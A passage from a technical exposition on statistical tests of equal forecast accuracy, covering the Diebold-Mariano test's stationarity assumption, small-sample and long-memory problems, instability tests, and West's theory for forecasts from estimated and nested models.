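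The inference fails because optimality restricts the errors and not their squares. Let the outcome be $y_t = a_t + b_t + n_t$, where the three parts are independent, have mean zero and are uncorrelated over time. Forecaster 1 learns $a_t$ in advance, forecaster 2 learns $b_t$, and each reports the best forecast given what she knows. Their errors are $b_t + n_t$ and $a_t + n_t$, so the expected differential under squared loss is

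$$E[d_t] = \mathrm{var}(b_t) - \mathrm{var}(a_t).$$

If $a_t$ is news about oil supply, its variance rises in an energy crisis, and forecaster 1 then has the lower expected loss. Anyone who knows a crisis has begun can predict this, although neither forecaster can improve her own forecasts.

The argument also assumes that both forecasters are trying to forecast accurately, but researchers often use a naive benchmark as one of the two forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compared forecasts of euro-area inflation from a simple autoregression with a constant forecast of 2 per cent, over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's errors had a first autocorrelation of 0.28, against 0.93 for the constant forecast. The loss differential was almost as persistent as the benchmark's errors, with a first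 autocorrelation of 0.86.

Even an optimal forecaster can have errors that are highly correlated over time if her loss is asymmetric. She biases her forecasts towards the kind of mistake that gives her a smaller loss, by an amount that depends on how uncertain she is, and uncertainty tends to change slowly.

### When shared non-stationarity cancels

Diebold's second argument is that forecasters rely on much of the same information, so their losses may share a non-stationary component. In his example both losses contain the same random walk $x_t$:

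$$L_{1t} = x_t + \varepsilon_{1t}, \qquad L_{2t} = x_t + \varepsilon_{2t}, \qquad d_t = \varepsilon_{1t} - \varepsilon_{2t}.$$

Suppose each forecast's loss is the sum of a shared random walk, which starts at zero, and its own noise term. If the steps of the walk and both noise terms are independent with variance 1, each loss has a variance of 101 in period 100. The random walk cancels in the differential $d_t$, which has a variance of 2 in every period. The assumption of covariance stationarity therefore holds for $d_t$ although it fails for both losses.

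Now let forecaster 1 bear twice the common component, so that $L_{1t} = 2x_t + \varepsilon_{1t}$. Then

$$d_t = x_t + \varepsilon_{1t} - \varepsilon_{2t},$$

and the differential contains a whole random walk. Subtracting the second loss has only reduced $2x_t$ to $x_t$, which is as non-stationary as before. The variance of $d_t$ is $t + 2$, and averaging does not help, because the average of the random walk over $T$ periods has variance

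$$\frac{(T+1)(2T+1)}{6T} \approx \frac{T}{3}.$$

After 100 periods the average differential has a standard deviation of about 5.8, compared with 0.14 in the original example, and this standard deviation grows as the record lengthens. Even if forecaster 1 bears only 10 per cent more of the common component than forecaster 2, the standard deviation after 100 periods is still 0.6, four times what it would be with exact cancellation.

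Overlapping information makes the forecasters' errors similar, which is not quite the same as giving their losses a common component. Suppose the errors are $e_{1t} = c_t + u_{1t}$ and $e_{2t} = c_t + u_{2t}$, where $c_t$ is a shared random walk. Under squared loss,

$$d_t = u_{1t}^2 - u_{2t}^2 + 2c_t(u_{1t} - u_{2t}).$$

The squares of $c_t$ cancel, but the last term remains. If the $u$'s are independent standard normal noise and $c_t$ starts at zero and has unit steps, the variance of the differential is $4 + 8t$. Under absolute loss, the magnitude of $c_t$ cancels once $c_t$ is far from zero, and the differential is $u_{1t} - u_{2t}$ or its negative, with a variance of 2.

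The Diebold-Mariano test still works despite this particular failure, because the differentials still have mean zero and are uncorrelated over time, and the estimated variance grows along with the true variance. Covariance stationarity is therefore not strictly necessary for the test, nor is it sufficient.

### What the data can reveal

Diebold considers his third argument the most important because it means the assumption can be checked against data. He suggests plotting the differentials, examining their autocorrelations and spectrum (which shows how much of the variance comes from slow and fast cycles), and testing for trends, structural breaks and a unit root (a random-walk component).

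These checks have little power in short samples. With 44 observations, a sample autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.15, so a true autocorrelation of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero. Yet ignoring autocorrelation that starts at 0.3 and decays geometrically understates the standard error of the average loss differential by about 27 per cent.

Unit-root tests also usually take a unit root as their null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show that one exists. Coroneo and Iacone could not reject a unit root in the loss differential for the one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts. That series could be a random walk, which would make the Diebold-Mariano test useless, or it could be stationary but persistent, in which case a longer record would solve the problem.

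Diebold notes that a loss differential with apparent breaks can still be covariance stationary if the breaks recur in a stable pattern. Suppose the expected differential is either 0.5 or −0.5 and switches with probability 0.02 each period, on top of independent noise with variance 1. Over all possible histories, the mean is zero and the autocovariances depend only on the distance between periods, so the assumption holds. The long-run variance is $1 + 0.25 \times 49 = 13.25$. But each regime lasts 50 periods on average, so a researcher with 100 periods will typically see about two switches, far too few to estimate that variance or to tell a recurring pattern from isolated breaks.

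Some violations cannot be detected from the data. In the earlier example, where a single random draw shifts every differential, the researcher observes only one history, and it looks stable.

### Few observations and fixed-smoothing inference

Even when the assumption holds, a short record may not be enough to estimate the long-run variance, and the estimate can be negative. Harvey and colleagues used simulations to compare several ways of handling a negative estimate. The table shows their results for 16 forecasts made six periods ahead with moderately autocorrelated errors, testing at the 10 per cent level. To measure power, they made one forecast's error variance seven times the other's and adjusted the thresholds so that every test had the correct size.

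| Treatment of the variance estimate | Size, % | Size-adjusted power, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if it is negative | 32.0 | not computed |
| Do not reject if it is negative | 13.4 | 38.7 |
| If negative, use the ordinary variance | 15.9 | 47.1 |
| If negative, use Newey-West | 20.2 | 42.9 |
| Always use Newey-West | 25.0 | 58.9 |
| Weighted periodogram with fixed smoothing | 10.6 | 55.2 |

The method in the last row, which Coroneo and Iacone had proposed in an earlier paper, has almost exactly the right size and gives up little power. It starts from the periodogram, which measures how strongly the differentials move in a cycle that repeats $j$ times over the record:

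$$I(\lambda_j) = \frac{1}{2\pi T}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t e^{i\lambda_j t}\right|^2, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{2\pi j}{T}.$$

The long-run variance is $2\pi$ times the spectrum at frequency zero, so the slowest cycles are the most informative about it. The estimate averages the first $m$ of them:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{2\pi}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I(\lambda_j).$$

This variance estimate is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Subtracting the sample average from the differentials does not change it, because a constant has no cycles. The estimate therefore also avoids the bias that the 1997 correction was meant to remove.

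With small $m$ the estimate is noisy, and fixed smoothing adjusts the threshold to allow for that noise. In large samples each periodogram value is proportional to the sum of two squared independent normal variables, one for the sine and one for the cosine part of the cycle. The estimate therefore behaves like $\omega^2$ times a chi-squared variable with $2m$ degrees of freedom, divided by $2m$. It is also independent of the average differential. Dividing a standard normal variable by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom gives a $t$ distribution, here with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Harvey and colleagues set $m$ to the cube root of $T$, rounded down. For 16 forecasts this gives two cycles, four degrees of freedom, and a 5 per cent threshold of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

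The higher threshold needlessly reduces power when there is no autocorrelation to estimate. For 16 one-step forecasts, the older test with the 1997 correction has a power of 82 per cent, compared with only 66 per cent for the periodogram test, and both have close to the right size. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the older test one step ahead and the periodogram test at longer horizons.

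No method does well with eight forecasts made six periods ahead. If the errors are highly autocorrelated, the periodogram test with two cycles has a size of 24 per cent. Using one cycle restores the size to 10 per cent, but the test then detects a twelvefold difference in error variance only 21 per cent of the time.

### Strong persistence and long memory

Fixed smoothing assumes that the spectrum is roughly flat over the slowest $m$ cycles, but for persistent differentials it falls steeply. Suppose each differential's deviation from the mean is $\rho$ times the previous deviation plus an independent shock. With $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 periods, the spectrum at the fourth cycle is 15 per cent of its value at frequency zero, and the average over the first four cycles is about 39 per cent of that value. The estimated standard error is therefore much too small, and including more cycles makes it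 even smaller.

Coroneo and Iacone simulated such differentials over 100 periods, with shocks of variance 1, and tested them using the fixed-smoothing thresholds. The table shows how often a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the null when it is true (the expected differential is 0) and when the expected differential is 1.

| $\rho$ | $m=1$, null true | $m=1$, null false | $m=4$, null true | $m=4$, null false | $m=21$, null true | $m=21$, null false |
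|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 99.1 | 5.1 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 72.6 | 5.7 | 99.3 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 31.9 | 7.9 | 69.4 | 29.3 | 92.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.7 | 51.5 | 70.7 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| 0.99 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

At $\rho = 0.99$ the test rejects equally often whether or not the null is true, so a rejection is no evidence against the null. A small $m$ keeps the size close to its nominal level up to about $\rho = 0.9$, but the test has little power at that point.

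Whether $\rho$ is too close to 1 depends on the length of the record. Coroneo and Iacone let $\rho$ approach 1 as the record grows, setting $\rho = 1 + c/T^{\alpha}$ with $c$ negative and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the average is then proportional to $T^{\alpha - 1/2}$, so the average still converges to its expectation if $\alpha$ is below 1/2, though more slowly than usual, but does not converge if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. With $c = -1$, the boundary $\alpha = 1/2$ corresponds to $\rho = 0.9$ for 100 periods and $\rho = 0.99$ for 10,000.

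In Coroneo and Iacone's inflation example, a moving-average benchmark had a mean squared error about seven times that of the autoregression when forecasting one quarter ahead. With the recommended three cycles, the test statistic was 2.09, below the 5 per cent threshold of 2.45. With twelve cycles, it was 3.67 and highly significant. They regard the first result as a loss of power and suspect that some rejections with many cycles are spurious.

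But the test may also have failed to reject because the evidence of a difference in accuracy is weak. If the differential's autocorrelation of 0.85 decays geometrically, 44 quarters carry only as much information about the mean as three or four independent observations. The median differential was also less than a third of the mean, so relatively few quarters account for much of the gap.

Long memory is a different kind of persistence, in which the autocovariances fade too slowly to have a finite sum. Typically, the autocovariance at lag $k$ shrinks in proportion to $k^{2\delta - 1}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. Such a series is covariance stationary, so it satisfies the assumption as Diebold states it, but its long-run variance is infinite. The standard deviation of the average falls in proportion to $T^{\delta - 1/2}$. With $\delta = 0.3$, halving it requires 32 times as many periods,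 rather than four times as many. A test that uses the ordinary standard error will therefore reject a true null more and more often as the sample grows.

Coroneo and Iacone cite a remedy by Kruse, Leschinski and Will, who replaced the usual standard error with one that accounts for the memory of the series. Kruse, Leschinski and Will had 4,883 observations, but with 50 or 100, long memory is hard to distinguish from an autoregression with $\rho$ near 1. Coroneo and Iacone consider the autoregression a better guide in samples of that size.

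### Relative accuracy that changes over time

Two forecasts can be called equally accurate if the expected loss differential is zero in every period, or if it only averages zero over the whole sample, with one forecast better in some periods and worse in others. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study the second null hypothesis in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*. They show that if the mean differential changes over time, the Diebold-Mariano test rejects this null too rarely when it is true, and its size falls to zero in large samples.

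A shift in the expected loss differential can inflate the variance estimate. Suppose the expected differential is −0.5 in the first half of the record and 0.5 in the second, with independent noise of variance 1. Neighbouring differentials then usually lie on the same side of the overall average, which looks like autocorrelation. The sample variance is about 1.25 and each of the first few autocovariances is about 0.25, so Newey-West with five lags gives a long-run variance of about 2.5, whereas the noise alone has a long-run variance of 1. The average must therefore be about 3.1 true standard errors from zero for the test statistic to reach the threshold of 1.96. Adding lags as the record grows increases the overstatement.

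Whether this is a mistake depends on what we treat as random. In the example with recurring switches, either forecaster could have had the longer spells in the lead, and the long-run variance should include that uncertainty. Harvey and colleagues treat the path of the mean as fixed, so only the noise around it contributes to the variance. Their conclusions concern average accuracy over the observed period and need not hold for any other.

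Their remedy is to subtract the average differential over nearby periods from each differential before estimating the long-run variance. The numerator of the statistic stays the same. In simulations with 150 periods and a mean that moves smoothly from −0.5 to 0.5, the original test at the 5 per cent level rejects a true null 0.1 per cent of the time and the modified test 4.9 per cent. The original test can also lose nearly all its power. In one design with 75 periods, where the more accurate forecast becomes the less accurate one a quarter or three quarters of the way through, its rejection rate barely rises above 5 per cent even when the average difference is large.

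Local averages also absorb some genuine autocorrelation, so the modified test handles strong persistence less well than the original. With 75 periods, a constant mean and noise whose long-run variance is nine times that of the uncorrelated case, the modified test has a size of 8.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original.

The modification matters only in some applications. Harvey and colleagues compared two models of UK house price growth over 132 quarters, one based on past prices and the other on the ratio of rents to prices. One quarter ahead, under absolute loss, the modification lowered the p-value in favour of the model based on past prices from 0.21 to 0.04. For forecasts of US output growth, where relative accuracy was more stable, the original and modified tests mostly agreed.

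Detecting temporary advantages requires testing the stricter null hypothesis that the expected differential is zero in every period. Giacomini and Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test averages the differential over a window that moves through the record. It rejects the null if the largest scaled average, in absolute value, exceeds a threshold that accounts for the search over windows. The window is a fixed share of the record, so a brief advantage can still average out within it.

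Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, use windows that become a vanishing share of the record as it grows. For a window of $\tau$ periods their statistic is

$$M = \max_{j}\left|\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{\tau}}\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+\tau} d_t\right|.$$

Windows that do not overlap are nearly independent, so $M$ behaves roughly like the largest absolute value among many independent normal variables. Extreme-value theory gives an explicit threshold for such a maximum. The test was designed mainly to withstand estimation error in forecasts from models, but it also detects short episodes better.

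The table gives their rejection rates, in per cent, for 400 forecasts and a 5 per cent significance level. In the last column, forecast 2 is better in the first tenth of the record and forecast 1 is better in the last tenth.

| Test | Equal accuracy | One better in last 20% | One better in last 10% | Opposite leads at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano | 5.8 | 35.6 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
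| Fluctuation, window of 40% of the record | 4.5 | 39.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Fluctuation, window of 14 periods | 12.6 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 47.2 |
| Local-window test, 14 periods | 6.6 | 38.3 | 24.5 | 34.1 |

The last two tests use the same statistic with different thresholds, and the fluctuation test rejects more often because its threshold is too low for such short windows. The local-window test is the better choice for brief or offsetting advantages, but it needs a fairly long record. With 100 forecasts and an advantage in the last 20 per cent, it rejects only 9 per cent of the time. If one forecast is better throughout, the Diebold-Mariano test is the most powerful.

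Changes in volatility can mislead tests that search over windows, because the largest average tends to come from the most volatile period. Demetrescu and colleagues simulated a fivefold rise in the variance of the underlying shocks late in the record, with both forecasts equally accurate throughout. With 400 forecasts, the unadjusted fluctuation test with short windows rejected equal accuracy 74 per cent of the time. Dividing each differential by an estimate of its local standard deviation reduced this rate to 4 per cent, though it was still 12 per cent with only 50 forecasts. The Diebold-Mariano test rejected 4 per cent of the time without adjustment. It compares a single average with its overall standard error, so it needs only the average long-run variance over the record.

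Demetrescu and colleagues found that the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted US housing starts more accurately than simple statistical methods mainly around the recessions of the early 1980s and the Covid pandemic. At other times, the survey and the simple methods were about equally accurate. They ran nearly 1,000 comparisons across variables and horizons, so some of their rejections are bound to be due to chance.

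Comparing forecasts over windows of time is less suitable when recurring economic conditions determine which forecast is more accurate. Suppose a predictor affects the outcome only when growth is low. Forecast 1 ignores it, and forecast 2 always uses it with the coefficient $\beta$ that is correct for low growth. If the predictor has variance $\sigma^2$, forecast 1's expected squared error is higher by $\beta^2\sigma^2$ when growth is low, and forecast 2's is higher by the same amount otherwise. If the two conditions are equally common, the expected differential is zero. The Diebold-Mariano assumption can hold here, and failing to reject equal average accuracy is correct, but someone who can observe growth could forecast more accurately by switching between the two.

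Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, test for this with the regression

$$d_t = \mu + \theta\,\mathbf{1}(S_t \geq \gamma) + u_t,$$

where $S_t$ is an observed variable such as growth and $\gamma$ is an unknown threshold. The null is $\mu = \theta = 0$. They compute a test statistic for each candidate threshold, usually between the 15th and 85th percentiles of $S_t$, and use the largest value or an average. Because the threshold has no meaning under the null, they simulate the critical values.

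For US stock returns from 1966 to 2011, they found that forecasts based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates were more accurate than the historical average return when output growth was low. The Diebold-Mariano and fluctuation tests did not detect this. The gain in power depends on choosing the right $S_t$, and trying several without correcting for the number tried would produce false findings.

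### Heavy tails and exact tests

Heavy-tailed errors can make the variance of the loss differential infinite, in which case the central limit theorem behind the test does not apply. Suppose one forecast error is so large that its loss differential, $X$, makes the others negligible. The average differential over the $T$ periods is then about $X/T$. If the researcher includes no autocovariances, the estimated standard error is about $|X|/T$, so the statistic is close to 1 or −1 and the test does not reject equal accuracy at the usual significance levels, whatever the other differentials are.

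Moderately heavy tails are less of a problem. Harvey and colleagues simulated short records and found similar results whether the errors were normal or followed a Student $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom, for which squared loss has finite variance.

Luger proposed exact tests that do not require any moments to exist. They replace the null of equal expected loss with exchangeability, which means that swapping the two forecasts' errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

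$$(e_{1t}, e_{2t}) \overset{d}{=} (e_{2t}, e_{1t}).$$

Swapping the errors turns $d_t$ into $-d_t$, so under this null the differential is symmetric about zero. For one-step forecasts, Luger assumes in effect that each differential is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the sizes of the differentials and the signs of the others. All $2^T$ sign patterns are then equally likely given the absolute values.

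Suppose six one-step forecasts give differentials of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 16. Of the 64 ways of assigning signs to these six numbers, only four give a sum of at least 16 in absolute value: all positive, all positive except the 1, and these two with every sign reversed. The p-value is therefore exactly 4/64, or 6.25 per cent. In longer series, a researcher can draw sign patterns at random instead of listing them all, and the test remains exact if the researcher includes the observed pattern among the draws when computing the p-value.

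The test allows large differentials to cluster in time and their variance to change or be infinite. Luger reports that it has similar power to the size-corrected Diebold-Mariano test. For forecasts several periods ahead, the record must be split into separate series, as in the sign test, with the same loss of power.

The drawback of Luger's method is that its null hypothesis is stronger than equal accuracy. Exchangeable forecasts with finite expected losses are equally accurate, but equally accurate forecasts need not be exchangeable, as in the earlier example of many small positive differentials and a few large negative ones. How the test behaves in such cases depends on the chosen statistic. Counting signs leads to the same false rejections as the sign test. If the statistic is the sum of the differentials, randomizing the signs gives a distribution with variance $\sum_t d_t^2$. In a long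 record, this is close to the true variance of the sum if the differentials are independent and have mean zero. The test is then approximately valid for equal expected loss, much like the Diebold-Mariano test, but this argument also requires a finite variance. If the differentials are skewed and so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, neither exchangeability nor this argument justifies the test.

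## West's extension to forecasts from estimated models

A researcher with two inflation models may want to know which would forecast better if each used its best parameter values, even though the actual forecasts used estimates. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed a theory for this kind of question, though Diebold objects to using forecast comparisons to answer it. West starts from the same average loss differential as Diebold and Mariano, but he tests a different null hypothesis and needs a different standard error and more assumptions.

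### The null hypothesis at the pseudo-true parameters

Let $\beta$ contain the parameters of both models, and let $d_t(\beta)$ be the loss differential in period $t$ if both forecasters had used those values. As the estimation sample grows, the estimates converge to the pseudo-true parameters $\beta^*$. For a regression estimated by least squares, these are the coefficients that minimize the model's expected squared error, and they exist even if the model is wrong. West's null hypothesis is

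$$E[d_t(\beta^*)] = 0.$$

Nobody observes $d_t(\beta^*)$. The researcher has only the differentials at the estimates, and these include estimation error.

In the earlier example of a series fluctuating around 0.1, the model with a constant, set to its true value, forecasts better than the model that predicts zero. West's null is therefore false, even when the constant is estimated from 100 observations and the two models' actual forecasts are equally accurate. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) instead includes the estimation error in the null.

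### Fixed, rolling and recursive estimation

Suppose the researcher has $R + P$ observations, initially estimates the models on the first $R$, and evaluates $P$ forecasts. ($P$ is what earlier sections called $T$.) West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguish three schemes for estimating the parameters. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates them once and uses those estimates for all $P$ forecasts. Under the rolling scheme, she uses the latest $R$ observations to re-estimate them before each forecast. Under the recursive scheme, she re-estimates them each time from all the observations so far, so the sample grows from $R$ to $R+1$, $R+2$ and so on.

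A larger $P$ gives more evidence about accuracy, and a larger $R$ gives better estimates. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found little guidance on how to balance the two. In published studies, $P/R$ ranges from 0.05 to 10, and equal splits are fairly common. West's theory lets both numbers grow while $P/R$ approaches a limit $\pi$.

### Why an assumption on the loss differential is not enough

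The fixed scheme shows most clearly what the Diebold-Mariano standard error leaves out. With one parameter and an estimate $\hat\beta$ close to $\beta^*$, the average differential is approximately

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_t d_t(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_t d_t(\beta^*) + F(\hat\beta - \beta^*),$$

where $F$ is the derivative of the expected loss differential with respect to the parameter, at $\beta^*$. The last term comes from a single draw, the first estimation sample, and it shifts the expected differential in every period by the same amount. As in the earlier example of a single random draw that shifts a whole series, a HAC estimator applied to the differentials cannot detect the shift, however many forecasts there are.

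The variance of the shift is proportional to $1/R$ and that of the first term to $1/P$, so if $P$ and $R$ grow together, the shift never becomes negligible by comparison. To account for it, West has to know how much $\hat\beta$ varies from one estimation sample to another, and he cannot learn this from the loss differentials.

West's conditions therefore apply jointly to the loss differential and the equations used to estimate the parameters. This is easy to overlook because many papers name the same statistic after both Diebold-Mariano and West. For example, Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, calls it the Diebold-Mariano-West statistic and credits both papers with a normal limit for stationary and ergodic data.

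Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, summarize these conditions. Let $h_t$ be the term whose sample average the estimator sets to zero. For a least squares regression of $y_t$ on $x_t$ with error $u_t$, it is $x_t u_t$. The estimates must satisfy

$$\hat\beta_t - \beta^* \approx B H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the average of $h$ over the estimation window, evaluated at $\beta^*$, and $B$ is a constant matrix. For a sample mean, $B$ is 1 and $H_t$ is the average deviation from the true mean. The vector that contains both $d_t(\beta^*)$ and $h_t$ must be covariance stationary, with weak dependence over time and enough finite moments. The derivative $F$ must be finite, and the variance of the limiting distribution must be positive.

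These conditions exclude cases that Diebold and Mariano allow. West and McCracken note that their version of these conditions rules out unit roots in the data, whereas two forecasts of a price that follows a random walk may well have stationary loss differentials. The theory also requires a parametric model with a fixed number of parameters, so it does not cover forecasts based on surveys or intuition.

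### The variance formula

Under these conditions, $\sqrt{P}$ times the average loss differential is approximately normal under the null, with variance

$$\Omega = S_{dd} + \lambda_{dh}\left(F B S_{dh}' + S_{dh} B' F'\right) + \lambda_{hh}\, F B S_{hh} B' F'.$$

$S_{dd}$ is the long-run variance of $d_t(\beta^*)$. If the parameters were known, it would be the only term, and the test would be Diebold and Mariano's. The last term is the variance due to estimation error. In it, $B S_{hh} B'$ measures how noisy the estimates are, and $F$ measures how strongly that noise affects the expected loss differential. The middle term contains $S_{dh}$, the long-run covariance between the loss differentials and $h_t$. This term can be positive or negative, so estimation error can also make the average loss differential less variable.

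The weights $\lambda_{dh}$ and $\lambda_{hh}$ depend on the estimation scheme and on $\pi$. West derived them for the recursive scheme, and West and McCracken derived them for the other two schemes.

| Scheme | Covariance weight $\lambda_{dh}$ | Variance weight $\lambda_{hh}$ | Weights when $P=R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}$ | $2\left[1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\right]$ | 0.31 and 0.61 |
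| Rolling, $\pi \leq 1$ | $\frac{\pi}{2}$ | $\pi - \frac{\pi^2}{3}$ | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| Rolling, $\pi > 1$ | $1-\frac{1}{2\pi}$ | $1-\frac{1}{3\pi}$ | |
| Fixed | 0 | $\pi$ | 0 and 1 |

The covariance weight is zero under the fixed scheme because no outcome from the evaluation period enters the estimates. Under the other two schemes, an outcome from that period first contributes to a forecast error and then enters the estimates used for later forecasts.

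The recursive weights come from adding up how much each observation contributes to all the estimates. An estimate based on $t$ observations gives each a weight of $1/t$. Every observation in the first sample therefore has a total weight of $1/R + 1/(R+1) + \dots$, or about $\ln(1+\pi)$, while one that arrives later, in period $s$, has about $\ln\frac{R+P}{s}$. If the $h_t$ are uncorrelated over time, the variance weight is the sum of the squared totals divided by $P$:

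$$\frac{1}{P}\left[R\ln^2(1+\pi) + \int_R^{R+P}\ln^2\frac{R+P}{s}\,ds\right] = 2\left[1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\right].$$

The covariance weight is the average of $\ln\frac{R+P}{s}$ over the evaluation period, which is half the variance weight. If the $h_t$ are correlated over time, the weights stay the same and $S_{hh}$ becomes a long-run variance.

As $P/R$ increases, the recursive scheme's covariance weight approaches 1 and its variance weight approaches 2. Both rolling weights approach 1, but the fixed scheme's variance weight grows without limit. To estimate $\Omega$, the researcher uses the actual $P/R$ for $\pi$, the average derivative of the differentials for $F$, and HAC estimates for the long-run variances.

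The shop that loses four times as much from running short as from overstocking shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose demand is symmetric around its mean with variance 1, and that the shop forecasts it with the average of the first $R$ observations. A slightly higher forecast saves 4 per unit in the half of periods when demand exceeds the forecast and costs 1 per unit in the other half, so $F = (-4 + 1)/2 = -1.5$. If the rival forecasts come from a buyer and involve no estimation, and the long-run variance of the loss differential is 3, then

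$$\Omega = 3 + 1.5^2\,\pi = 3 + 2.25\,\pi.$$

With $P = R$, this variance is 5.25. A researcher who used 3 instead would reject a true null about 14 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. The shop's loss has a kink at zero, but McCracken showed in 2000 that this is allowed, because only the expected loss needs to be differentiable.

### When estimation error drops out

In many comparisons the last two terms of the formula vanish, and the statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. One reason is that $P$ is small relative to $R$, as Chong and Hendry noted in 1986. All the weights approach zero as $\pi$ does. At $P/R = 0.1$, the recursive weights are about 0.05 and 0.09, and ignoring estimation error in the shop example would understate the standard error by less than 4 per cent. But there is no general threshold below which $P/R$ is small enough. Ignoring estimation error was sometimes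 harmful even at 0.25, the lowest ratio in West and McCracken's simulations.

Estimation error also drops out if $F = 0$, which happens when the researcher estimates both models by least squares and evaluates them by squared error. The derivative of a model's expected squared error is $-2E[x_t u_t]$, and least squares converges to the coefficients that make this zero. Because these coefficients minimize expected squared error, an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{R}$ raises the expected loss only by order $1/R$, which still goes to zero when multiplied by $\sqrt{P}$. In the example of a series with variance 1 and an estimated constant, the increase is exactly $1/R$. With $R = P = 100$ and normal errors, that is 0.01, compared with a standard error of about 0.14 for the model's average squared error.

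Neither model needs to be correct for this, but the loss used for evaluation has to match the one used for estimation. Absolute error works if the researcher also estimates the models by minimizing absolute errors. The shop used an average, which minimizes squared error, so estimation error mattered.

Data revisions can also make estimation error affect the variance. Clark and McCracken report in their 2010 chapter that estimation error still drops out if revisions are news, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the first release. If the first release contains measurement noise that later revisions remove, estimation error affects the variance even when the models are estimated by least squares and the forecasts are evaluated by squared error.

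Estimation error can also matter for each term separately and yet cancel in the sum. West's theory applies to averages other than the loss differential, and the simplest case of cancellation is a test of whether a model's forecast errors have mean zero. Let the model be a constant plus independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$. Raising the constant by one unit lowers every forecast error by one unit, so $F = -1$, while $B = 1$ and $h_t$ is the error itself. The formula, with the forecast error in place of $d_t$, becomes

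$$\Omega = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2\lambda_{dh} + \lambda_{hh}).$$

Under the recursive scheme, $\lambda_{hh}$ is twice $\lambda_{dh}$, so $\Omega = \sigma^2$, as if the constant were known. An unusually high outcome produces a positive error now, but it also raises later forecasts and so lowers later errors. When $P = R$, this offset reduces $\Omega$ to two thirds of $\sigma^2$ under the rolling scheme, while $\Omega$ is $2\sigma^2$ under the fixed scheme, which has no offset. A 5 per cent test that ignored estimation error would therefore have a size of 5 per cent under the recursive scheme, 1.6 per cent under the rolling scheme and 17 per cent under the fixed scheme.

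When the terms for parameter estimation error vanish, West's formula reduces to Diebold and Mariano's, but the researcher still needs West's conditions on the models and estimators to show that those terms vanish.

### Models with many parameters

The argument for $F = 0$ requires the extra loss from estimation to be of order $1/R$, which may not hold for models with many predictors. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, study the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many to zero. Let $r^2$ be the average squared gap between the model's forecasts at the estimated parameters and those at the pseudo-true ones. In a simple case with normal errors and a correct linear model, estimation raises $\sqrt{P}$ times the average squared error by $\sqrt{P}\,r^2$ on average.

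Under general conditions, $r^2$ shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log p}/\sqrt{R}$, where $p$ is the number of predictors. If $P/R$ stays constant, $\sqrt{P}\,r^2$ grows with $p$ even though the loss functions match. No other method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. The shift vanishes if only a few predictors matter and some further conditions hold, because the Lasso then converges faster. Escanciano and Parra recommend making $P$ smaller than $R$, and their simulations support this.

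If the losses do not match, as when a researcher fits a Lasso to squared errors but evaluates it by absolute or percentage error, the effect of estimation generally diverges even at the faster rate. Escanciano and Parra suggest that this could explain why simple statistical models beat machine learning methods under a percentage error in an influential 2018 comparison by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos. Anatolyev studied less extreme cases, in which the number of predictors grows more slowly than the sample. West's normal distribution then gains either extra variance or a bias, depending on the test, and a modified statistic can remove most of the resulting size distortion.

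### Why nested models break the theory

Economists often compare a small model with a larger one that adds predictors. For example, the small model might forecast stock returns using only their historical average, and the larger one might add the dividend yield. The small model is nested in the larger one because setting the added coefficients to zero turns the larger model into the smaller.

Under squared loss, the two models have equal expected loss at the pseudo-true parameters only if the additional coefficients are zero there. In that case, both models make the same forecast in every period, so $d_t(\beta^*)$ is always zero. $S_{dd}$, $S_{dh}$ and $F$ are then zero, which makes $\Omega$ zero and violates West's requirement that the variance be positive.

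The observed differentials are not zero, because the researcher estimates the larger model's extra coefficients, but under the null they consist entirely of estimation error. Suppose the outcomes are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The small model always predicts 0, and the larger one predicts $m$, the average of the first $R$ outcomes. With the small model as forecast 1,

$$d_t = y_t^2 - (y_t - m)^2 = 2m y_t - m^2.$$

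These differentials have a standard deviation of $2|m|$, given $m$. If $\bar y$ is the average outcome over the $P$ evaluation periods, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{P}\,(2m\bar y - m^2)}{2|m|} = \pm\sqrt{P}\,\bar y - \frac{\sqrt{P}\,|m|}{2},$$

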